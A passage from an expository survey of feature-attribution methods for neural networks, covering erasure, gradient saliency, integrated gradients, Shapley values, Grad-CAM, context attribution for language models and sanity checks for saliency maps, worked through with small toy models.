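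They approximate the answer with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its choices. A second model, the policy, takes the classifier's internal representation of each word in turn and outputs a probability of removing that word. If the classifier gives the remaining text a new label, the reward is 1/|D|, and otherwise it is zero. A penalty for switching between keeping and removing neighbouring words in a sentence makes the policy more likely to remove whole phrases. The classifier stays fixed.

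Leaving the penalty aside, a policy that always changes the label by removing two words earns an average reward of 0.5, the same as one that removes a single word and succeeds half the time. Under this training objective, removing fewer words can therefore make up for changing the label less often, and the policy isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set of words.

The test data came from about 870,000 TripAdvisor reviews with separate ratings from 1 to 5 for aspects such as rooms and service. These ratings usually rise and fall together, so for each of four aspects the researchers chose the 50,000 reviews in which that aspect's rating differed most from the others. They trained policies for two classifiers, a Bi-LSTM and a memory network that uses attention to weight words and sentences.

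The published results are four sample reviews with the removed words marked. In these, the policies found phrases about the relevant aspect. The Bi-LSTM needed more removals, and its policy sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky take this as a sign that the memory network is the better sentiment model. They may be right, since the Bi-LSTM's accuracy was only 29.8 per cent for rooms and 30.5 per cent for value, with five ratings to choose from. But each classifier had its own policy, so the extra removals could also come from a policy that searched badly, and four reviews are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

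### Single and joint erasure in the example models

Erasure is easy to apply to f = min(1, x1 + x2) and g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (1,1), where both output 1. The scores here are plain differences in output:

| Erased | Fall in the either-input model f | Fall in the both-inputs model g |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |

Erasing one input at a time gives scores of (0,0) in f and (1,1) in g, which equal the gradients at this point. Erasure changes an input by much more than the tiny amount used to define a gradient, but in f the remaining input still keeps the output at its maximum. The two methods give different scores for f at (0.6, 0.6). The output there is also 1 and the gradient is still (0,0), but erasing either input lowers the output to 0.6, so each scores 0.4. These scores add up to 0.8, while erasing both inputs lowers the output by 1.

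Joint erasure gives the same result for both models at (1,1), so telling them apart requires both single and joint erasure. The search for the fewest removals also separates them, but its answer is easy to misread. If any output below 0.5 counts as a changed answer, changing the answer in f requires removing both inputs, because either one is enough by itself. In g, removing one input is enough because both are required, so the search would return x1 or x2 arbitrarily, although their roles are identical.

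Real documents often resemble f. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents that state the relevant fact more than once. They first hid the passage that a benchmark lists as the evidence, then every passage they had found that states the fact. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered 29 of these questions correctly. It still answered 86 per cent of them correctly with the listed passage hidden, but only 31 per cent with all the passages hidden. Across four models, each with only 25 to 32 correct answers to begin with, 41 to 56 per cent of those answers stayed correct when the listed passage was hidden but became wrong when all the passages were.

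Yuan and colleagues conclude that hiding one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, and hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model used. Hiding passages also can't remove what the model has memorized, and *Cited but Unused* (2026) points out that a model may produce the same answer from memory.

### Scores for large language models

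A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Each step is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so the methods for sentiment classifiers also apply. Li and colleagues applied gradient saliency to generated text in 2015, using a network trained to repeat its input sentence. When the network produced "hate", the gradient was largest around "hate" in the input. Later in the sentence, influence shifted from the input toward the words already produced. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) adapted both gradients and erasure to explain how GPT-2 and GPT-Neo predict the next token.

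For one token, the usual number to explain is its logit or log-probability. For a whole response y to a prompt x, it is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

F(x; y) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) and *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both use this sum. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, F is log 0.36, or −1.02.

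**Gradient scores.** One backward pass from the chosen number gives the gradient for every token in the prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) score each token by the length of its part of the gradient of the target logit. This length is the greatest rate at which a small move of the token's vector, in any direction, can change the logit. They also offer versions that differentiate other quantities, one for the model's whole distribution over next tokens and one for its confidence.

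*ABLE* (2026) instead uses gradient times input, the dot product of a token's vector with its gradient. This signed number estimates how much the output would fall if the token's vector were set to zero, assuming the model is linear between the vector and zero. For f at (0.6, 0.6), the estimate is zero for each input, but erasing either one lowers the output by 0.4.

**Erasure scores.** The current name for single erasure is leave-one-out attribution. In Liu, Kandpal and Raffel's *AttriBoT* (2024), the score of a passage s in a context C, for a response R to a question Q, is

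log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without s).

After each erasure, the model only computes how likely the original response would have been, and doesn't write a new one. If erasing a passage lowers the middle probability in the three-token example from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is log 4, or 1.39. This score doesn't involve dividing by S, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.39 scores 0.93 and the fall from 0.9 to 0.3 scores 1.10.

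Fixing the response reduces the compute needed, since one forward pass can score all its tokens, but it ties the score to the exact wording. If the model would have expressed the same idea in other words after the erasure, the original wording becomes less likely and the score rises, even though the meaning is unchanged. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes this weakness. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky used negative scores to find errors, but an extension of leave-one-out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets them to zero.

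Testing each sentence in a 100-sentence context takes 101 runs of the model, one with the full context and one per erased sentence. *AttriBoT* combines several ways to reduce this computation. It reuses stored computations for the text before the erased passage, which about halves the computation, and it can use a smaller model from the same family in place of the original. It can also erase whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that scored highest. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs for the second step takes about 32 runs, and the later runs use a shorter text. But if two paragraphs state the same fact, erasing either may change little, so the paragraph step can discard both.

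Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, connect erasure to the gradient. They give each token a weight w that runs from 0, when the token is fully present, to 1, when it is fully masked. If F(w) is the model's output as one token's weight changes, then for a sufficiently well-behaved model

F(1) = F(0) + F′(0) + F″(0)/2 + F‴(0)/6 + …

The left side is the output after erasure, and a gradient method keeps only the first two terms on the right. Liaw and colleagues compute those two terms exactly and use derivatives in random directions to estimate the higher-order terms for all tokens together. Under their assumption about how quickly the terms shrink, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. The either-input model isn't well-behaved in this sense because it has a kink. At (0.6, 0.6) all its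 derivatives are zero, yet erasing an input lowers the output by 0.4.

In *DeltaTrace*, Liang and colleagues jointly erase the prompt tokens under study by replacing them all with an end-of-sequence token, and measure the change in F. They then divide this change among the tokens in one backward pass. The pass uses each operation's average slope between the original and erased runs instead of its ordinary slope, so the tokens' shares add up to the measured change.

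Long responses raise a further difficulty, because when a model reasons step by step, its later tokens depend on its earlier output. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that most methods add up the prompt's direct effects on each token of the answer, and so miss effects that pass through intermediate tokens. Suppose an intermediate token depends entirely on prompt token A, and the final token depends 80 per cent on that intermediate token and 20 per cent on prompt token B. The direct scores for the final token are 0 for A and 0.2 for B. Walker and Ewetz multiply the shares along each path and add up the paths, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. To do this, they set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to 1, so their result can't show which tokens counted against the answer.

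All these calculations need access to the model's internals, or at least to the probabilities it assigns to a response the user supplies. Companies that offer a model only through an online interface typically provide neither, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). Users of such models can still erase part of the prompt, but they can only compare the new response with the old one.

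## Why the plain gradient misjudges contribution, and the methods meant to correct it

One factor can account for nearly all of a model's output even when the gradient with respect to that factor is close to zero. For example, if a model has a single input x and outputs 1 − exp(−5x), the output rises from 0 to 0.993 as x rises from 0 to 1. The gradient at x = 1 is only 5·exp(−5), or 0.034, because most of the rise happens at lower values of x. Treating the gradient as a measure of contribution therefore underestimates x's contribution by a factor of about thirty. This problem, called saturation, is also why the saliency map of the either-input model f = min(1, x1 + x2) was blank at (1,1).

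It also happens in large networks. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a blog post by the group that developed integrated gradients, describes an image network that correctly labelled a photograph "fireboat" with probability 0.999961. In a linear model with no bias, the products of gradient and pixel value would add up to the output. Here they added up to 0.000046, and the brightest pixels in the map lay below a bridge, away from the boat. When the group dimmed the photograph towards black, the probability stayed nearly flat until only about a fifth of the brightness remained.

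Some of this comes from explaining a probability, which levels off near 1. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) consider a probability computed from the sum x1 + x2, starting at 0.5 when both are zero. At (50,0), x1 gets credit for the whole rise of 0.5. At (100,100), each input gets 0.25, so the credit for x1 has halved even though x1 has doubled. They recommend explaining the class score instead, before it is converted to a probability. This removes the saturation caused by that conversion but not saturation in the hidden layers, which is the kind f has.

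### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels in places that seem irrelevant. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. They added imperceptible noise to an image and recorded the gradient for one pixel as they moved gradually from the original to the noisy version. The gradient changed considerably, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

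A one-input model shows how this can happen. The score S = x + 0.001·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its gradient is 1 + cos(1000x), which swings between 0 and 2. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇S(x + εk), where each εk is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

With σ = 0.01 and 50 copies, the average for this model is typically within about 0.1 of the overall slope, which is 1. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Using 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

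The SmoothGrad paper compared its maps by eye with those from plain gradients and integrated gradients, on a random sample of 200 images, and found its own more coherent. It also acknowledges that the speckle in plain gradient maps might accurately describe what the network does. Averaging the gradients gives, in effect, the gradient of a blurred model, whose output at each point is the average of the original model's outputs nearby. If the fluctuations removed by averaging affect the original model's decisions, a SmoothGrad map hides them.

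Averaging does little to correct for saturation. For the output 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise with σ = 0.2 raises the expected gradient from 0.034 to 0.056, far below the output of 0.993. For f at (1,1), the same noise gives each input an expected gradient of about 0.0002. Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If a pixel is completely white, half of its noisy copies lie above that range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and reports that their share can be as high as 12.6 per cent.

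### Sign, size and gradient times input

Gradient saliency discards the sign of each entry and ignores how large the input factor is. Gradient times input keeps both:

ai = xi · ∂S/∂xi.

Gradient × input needs one backward pass and a multiplication. For the investment model, it recovers the two contributions, which the plain gradient ranked in the wrong order. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's share. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows that LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input when all the units are piecewise linear and the shares include the biases.

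Gradient times input is still only as good as the gradient at estimating what setting an input to zero would do. It gives 0.034 for the one-input model and (0,0) for f at (1,1). For the both-inputs model g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), it gives (1,1) at the same point, whose sum is twice the output.

The gradient times input score can also jump when the input barely changes. For the output max(0, x − 10), both the output and the score for x are zero at x = 9.99. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the bias gets −10. In a simulated test on DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input gave too much weight to weak matches with the patterns the network was meant to detect, which they attributed to jumps of this kind.

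If black is encoded as 0, multiplying the gradient by the input always gives a black pixel a score of zero. The map therefore can't highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball. Smilkov and colleagues also point out that multiplication can copy edges from the photograph into the map, making it look sharper even where the gradient has no edges.

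### Coarser maps: Grad-CAM

The maps considered so far score each pixel, which is often more detail than a reader can interpret. *Grad-CAM* scores positions in a late convolutional layer instead. Such a layer consists of many feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. Let A^k_ij be the value of feature map k at row i and column j, Z the number of positions, and S the class score. Grad-CAM computes one weight per feature map and then a weighted sum:

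αk = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂A^k_ij, summed over all positions,

L_ij = max(0, Σ αk · A^k_ij), summed over all feature maps.

Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the grid has 14 by 14 positions, so each position covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Software then enlarges the grid to fit the picture. The map loses detail but separates classes more clearly. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both labels, while Grad-CAM highlighted a different animal for each. The *Grad-CAM* paper also offers a combined version that multiplies the two maps to recover detail such as stripes, but this version again discards negative signals during the backward pass.

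Averaging the gradient over all positions, as Grad-CAM does, causes a further error. Suppose the only feature map has two positions, with values of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, and the class score is twice the left value. The gradient is 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so its average is 1. Grad-CAM then gives 1 on the left and 3 on the right, so the position with no effect on the score appears brighter. Multiplying value and gradient at each position before adding up the feature maps gives 2 and 0, which is correct. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes this change and proves that, for networks ending in a single fully connected layer, the result reflects the locations the model used.

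The error also shows up in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most Grad-CAM-type methods still gave that part positive scores (*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*).

### Integrated gradients

Sampling close to the input can't cure saturation if the model is flat for some distance around it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore average the gradient along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Their method, integrated gradients, gives factor i of a model F the score

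IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the gradient is taken at the baseline, and at α = 1 at the actual input. With a black baseline, the points in between are darker copies of the photograph. In the fireboat example, the darker copies had large gradients on the boat and its spout of water. The gradients at full brightness, where the probability had levelled off, added almost nothing.

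For the output 1 − exp(−5x) with baseline 0, the integral is 0.993. A program approximates the integral by averaging over m evenly spaced points. Using the right-hand end of each interval gives 0.87 with 20 points, 0.94 with 50 and 0.985 with 300. Each point requires its own backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the correct total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise users to check the sum and add points if it is too far from that total.

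They argue for the method from axioms, properties that any attribution method should have. Two carry most of the argument:

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one factor only, and the outputs differ, that factor must get a non-zero score. The gradient violates this wherever the model has levelled off. A companion condition gives zero to any factor the function does not depend on.
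- **Implementation invariance:** if two networks give equal outputs for every input, their attributions must be equal too.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017, satisfies sensitivity but not implementation invariance. It works backwards through the network like backpropagation, but at each unit it replaces the gradient with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the baseline. It needs only one backward pass, and it still works when a unit saturates because the ratio covers the whole change from the baseline, not just the slope at the current input. But multiplying these ratios from layer to layer does not always give the ratio for the whole network, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

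For inputs that are never negative, these two networks, adapted from an example by Sundararajan and colleagues, always have the same output:

max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − x2).

At (3,1) both networks output 1. With baseline (0,0), DeepLIFT's basic rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because it uses only the gradient of the overall function. This is not always an advantage, since someone who wants to know how a particular network reached its answer may care about its internal steps, and implementation invariance excludes any method whose scores depend on them.

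### Completeness and its proof

Integrated gradients also has completeness: the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′). The proof takes three lines. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at a point on the line. By the chain rule,

h′(α) = Σ (xi − x′i) · ∂F/∂xi.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IGi.

Sensitivity follows because, if only one factor differs from the baseline, the others score zero and that factor gets the whole difference in output.

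The proof needs the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line, not just at almost every point of the input space. For example, the minimum of x1 and x2 has a kink wherever the two are equal. The line from (0,0) to (1,1) lies entirely on that kink, so the integral has no definite value without a convention for the gradient there.

Completeness would also hold if the path followed a curve instead of a straight line, or raised x1 to its final value before changing x2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods with a single fixed path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to factors that have interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples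 to the original uniqueness claims, and supply four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

### The choice of baseline

For both example models, the line from the baseline (0,0) to the input (1,1) consists of the points (α, α). The gradient of the either-input model f is (1,1) until α reaches 0.5 and (0,0) after that. The gradient of the both-inputs model g is (0,0) until α reaches 0.5 and (1,1) after that. Averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, which loses the information about where along the line each one responds to its inputs.

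Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Output of f at baseline | Scores for f | Output of g at baseline | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

With the last two baselines, the scores separate the models only because f already outputs 1 at those baselines, leaving no difference in output to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues advise against such baselines and recommend one where the output is near zero, so that the scores describe the input alone.

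They add that the baseline should carry no signal at all, as well as giving a near-zero output. If the baseline were a picture of a microscope with tiny changes that brought its score for "elephant" to zero, the attributions for an elephant photograph would contain traces of the altered microscope. They prefer a black image to one of random noise, which also carries no signal, partly because the resulting maps look cleaner. But a black baseline makes xi − x′i zero for every black pixel, so the black ball on a white background again gets no credit. For text they use a vector of zeros because, they say, training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. The zero vector doesn't correspond to any word.

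Despite these uncertainties, the method has helped find real faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, and noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. They then examined the network and found that its design made it treat such atoms alike. Attributions for another network, which classifies questions, showed that it used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

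How much these methods improve on simpler ones depends on the model. Shrikumar and colleagues used attributions to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another, testing 1,000 images for each conversion. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that saturation was rare in that network. A version of DeepLIFT that treats positive and negative contributions separately did better than either.

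### Shapley values and the structure that sums conceal

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Applied to a model, it starts from the baseline and switches the factors to their actual values one after another, crediting each with the change in output at its turn. It then averages these credits over all possible orders:

φi = (1/n!) Σ [F(factors before i, and i) − F(factors before i)],

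where the sum runs over the n! orders of the n factors, and F(…) is the output when only the listed factors have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline.

With two factors there are only two orders:

| Order | Credit in f (x1, x2) | Credit in g (x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| x2, then x1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In f, the factor added first gets all the credit because it is enough on its own to produce the output. In g, the factor added last gets all the credit because the output appears only when both are present. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5) for both models, the same scores as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's basic rule.

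Both models output 0 at (0,0) and 1 at (1,1), so completeness requires the two scores to sum to 1. The inputs have interchangeable roles and equal values, so symmetry requires the scores to be equal. Any method that meets both conditions must therefore give (0.5, 0.5) for either model. Even when computed exactly, these scores can't show a reader that one input suffices for f while g needs both.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree in other cases. For the minimum of x1 and x2 at (1,3), with baseline (0,0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". They choose integrated gradients partly because it takes less computation. Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of the factors, and 20 factors have 1,048,576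 subsets. Sampling only some of the orders in which factors can be added reduces the work but introduces random error.

To compute Shapley values, one must also decide what it means for a factor to be absent. The formula above sets absent factors to the baseline, which can create inputs unlike any in the data. Sarpong and Commey explain that one can instead average over the cases in the data that match the factors present. If ears and whiskers always appear together, every case that matches on ears also has whiskers, so both f and g give their full output for ears alone. This keeps the inputs realistic but removes the cases in which the models differ.

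Scoring pairs of factors as well as single factors would distinguish f from g. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to groups. The version for single factors and pairs gives each input in f a score of 1 and the pair −1, because the second input adds nothing to the first. In g, each input scores 0 and the pair scores 1. Both sets of scores sum to 1. But a text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs, too many to show by highlighting the text, and groups of three would need separate scores.

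### The dispute over axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found the available tests ambiguous. If deleting the top-scoring pixels barely changes the output, the attribution may be wrong, or the model may have responded oddly to a damaged image unlike anything in its training data. Axioms avoid this ambiguity, since anyone who accepts them and chooses a baseline can calculate the scores that follow. Li and colleagues could only give reasons to expect their scores to work.

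The premises still need justification. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Cost shares must add up to the total because the whole bill has to be paid, but explanations don't have that constraint. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves say completeness is clearly desirable when the model's output is used as a number, as in setting insurance premiums, and not just to pick the top label. Together with completeness, symmetry forces f and g to have the same scores, even though symmetry seems hard to object to.

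Taimeskhanov and Garreau, whose bound ties such methods to gradient times input, consider completeness and sensitivity too restrictive. They also show that the axioms are hard to adjust. For example, requiring completeness for every baseline x′ at once, to avoid choosing one, works only if F is constant. The scores don't depend on x′, but their sum would have to equal F(x) − F(x′) for every x′.

Their alternative keeps linearity and starts from models simple enough to explain directly. With two inputs between 0 and 1, the simplest model outputs 1 inside a rectangle, where x1 is between a and b and x2 is between c and d, and 0 outside it. They give x1 a score of d − c if it lies between a and b, and x2 a score of b − a if it lies between c and d. An input outside its range scores 0. If the rectangle covers nearly all values of x2, the condition on x2 almost always holds, so x1 should get most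 of the credit.

A fine grid of rectangles with suitable weights can approximate any continuous model. Adding up the scores for the rectangles and making the grid ever finer gives

a1 = ∫ F(x1, y) dy and a2 = ∫ F(y, x2) dy, with y running from 0 to 1.

Each score is thus the average output when one factor keeps its value and the other takes every value equally often. At (1,1), f outputs 1 as long as one input stays at 1, so its scores are (1, 1). When one input of g stays at 1, the output equals the other input, so its scores are (0.5, 0.5). This method distinguishes the models, and its scores can naturally be read as measuring how sufficient each factor is for the output.

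The method also has substantial drawbacks. Its scores for f sum to 2, and it can give a positive score to a factor the model ignores. For example, if F = x1, then at (1,1) the ignored x2 scores 0.5, the average of F over all values of x1. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that choosing other scores for the simple models leads to several existing methods. The building blocks therefore need to be justified instead of the axioms, but they are at least easier to examine.

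Sarpong and Commey take a more conciliatory view in their 2026 taxonomy. They describe each method by up to five choices:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a factor to be absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the distribution of perturbed inputs
- the conservation rule, which fixes what quantity a method passes back through the network

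They conclude that every method relies on assumptions, and that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. A reader could then see, for instance, that two studies disagree because one used a black baseline and the other a blurred photograph, although the checklist wouldn't show which baseline was right for the question.

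### Changing the model instead

The corrections above leave the model alone. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, change how it learns, so that its plain gradient becomes easier to use. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that adding noise to the training images made gradient maps cleaner. Bhusal and colleagues begin with a model of one layer, F = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function and w the list of weights. If C is the greatest curvature of H, the gradients at two inputs u and v differ by at most

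C · ‖w‖² · ‖u − v‖.

Smaller weights and a less curved function therefore give more stable maps. The result covers only one layer, and it doesn't apply to a ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero.

For deep networks, they use adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the loss, and the network trains on the altered image. They combine this with a smoothing block that blurs the feature maps of an early layer and adds the result to the originals. The table shows their results for plain gradients on pictures of clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ten-class part of ImageNet (ImageNette). Sparsity is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the map. Output-side instability is higher when the map changes a lot between inputs with similar class scores.

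| Data | Training | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Output-side instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 |
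| | Adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser, and they changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but they were less stable by the output-side measure. Smoothing restored some of that stability, but on all three datasets the maps were still less stable by this measure than after ordinary training. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on ImageNette.

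In a study, 65 participants rated the maps from the smoothed networks as more sufficient and more trustworthy. Such ratings can't show that a map matches what the network does. The maps also come from a different, less accurate network, so they can't explain the original network's outputs.

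## Does a saliency map depend on the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that visual appeal often guided the design of new saliency methods. Vedaldi, Simonyan's co-author on the 2013 paper, had already written with Fong (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, that most existing visualisations were "primarily heuristic" and their meaning unclear, because the field lacked a formal account of what it means to explain a classifier.

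The charge that these methods are unprincipled combines three complaints: no argument connects the computed quantity to an explanation, researchers chose methods by how the pictures looked, and nobody has established what a user may conclude from a map. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, focus on the last two. A striking image can produce a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it represents the network faithfully, and a researcher who inspects a few maps can easily select the ones that fit what she already believes. Leavitt and Morcos accept intuition as a source of ideas but want hypotheses that an experiment could refute. An experiment could refute "Covering the ears lowers the cat score more than covering any other patch of the same size", but "The ears matter to this network" is too vague to test.

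The plain gradient has a good defence against the complaint about missing arguments. It measures local sensitivity exactly, and anyone can check it by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again. Fong and Vedaldi exempt it when they criticise other methods for altering backpropagation by rules of thumb. It also fits their definition of an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. Here the rule is the linear approximation around the image, and its prediction error measures how faithful it is.

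On this view, the mistake is to interpret a rate of change as a contribution or a reason. One of Fong and Vedaldi's objections supports the same conclusion. For a linear classifier w·x + b, the gradient is w for every image, so it can't indicate what is salient in a particular one. The gradient is still correct, because a linear model's sensitivity to each pixel is the same for every image. But someone who wants to know which part of a particular image mattered needs a different quantity. The reply also doesn't cover guided backpropagation and other methods that don't compute a true gradient.

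### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that, at a minimum, any saliency map meant to help find faults in a network should change when the network changes. To test this, they replaced learned weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. In the cascading version of the test, they started at the output layer and worked down until no learned weights were left, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others. They also tested smaller networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

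In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. This network can only guess on new images, because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the pictures. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't show what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of a method whose explanations of CT scans stay the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

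They compared the maps using several measures. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures patch by patch. They also correlated the maps' histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in a picture.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
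|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also fails. But the result for Grad-CAM depends on how similarity is measured. When measured by SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

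The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights, and the rank correlation of their absolute values with those of the original maps remained high. But when the values kept their signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. If an image has 20 white pixels with value 1 and 80 black pixels with value 0, and it is multiplied separately by two unrelated random gradients, the black pixels score zero in both products. The rank correlation of the absolute values is therefore about 0.98 on average. If the signs are kept, the average correlation is zero. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied to the 2018 results that their method passes the cascading test when the signs are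 kept.

### Maps that resemble edge detection

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those produced by guided backpropagation. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may take it for a part of the image that influenced the network's output, when the outline could have come from the photograph alone.

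To understand the resemblance, they analysed a network that sums the ReLU outputs of a single convolutional layer. A row of six pixels with values 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 is enough to show the effect. Suppose each neighbouring pair feeds a unit that outputs max(0, 3·right − left). Every unit is on except the one across the edge, where 0.3 − 0.5 is negative. The gradient of the summed output with respect to the four inner pixels is 2, 3, −1 and 2, so the two pixels at the edge differ from the rest. Other weights would change these numbers, but the pixels inside an even area would still all get the same value, so only the edge can stand out, whether the weights are trained or random.

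Adebayo and colleagues raise the possibility that a similar effect occurs in networks with many layers. They also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation and deconvnets partly reconstruct the input picture and, under certain conditions, do so even when the weights are random.

### Competition between classes

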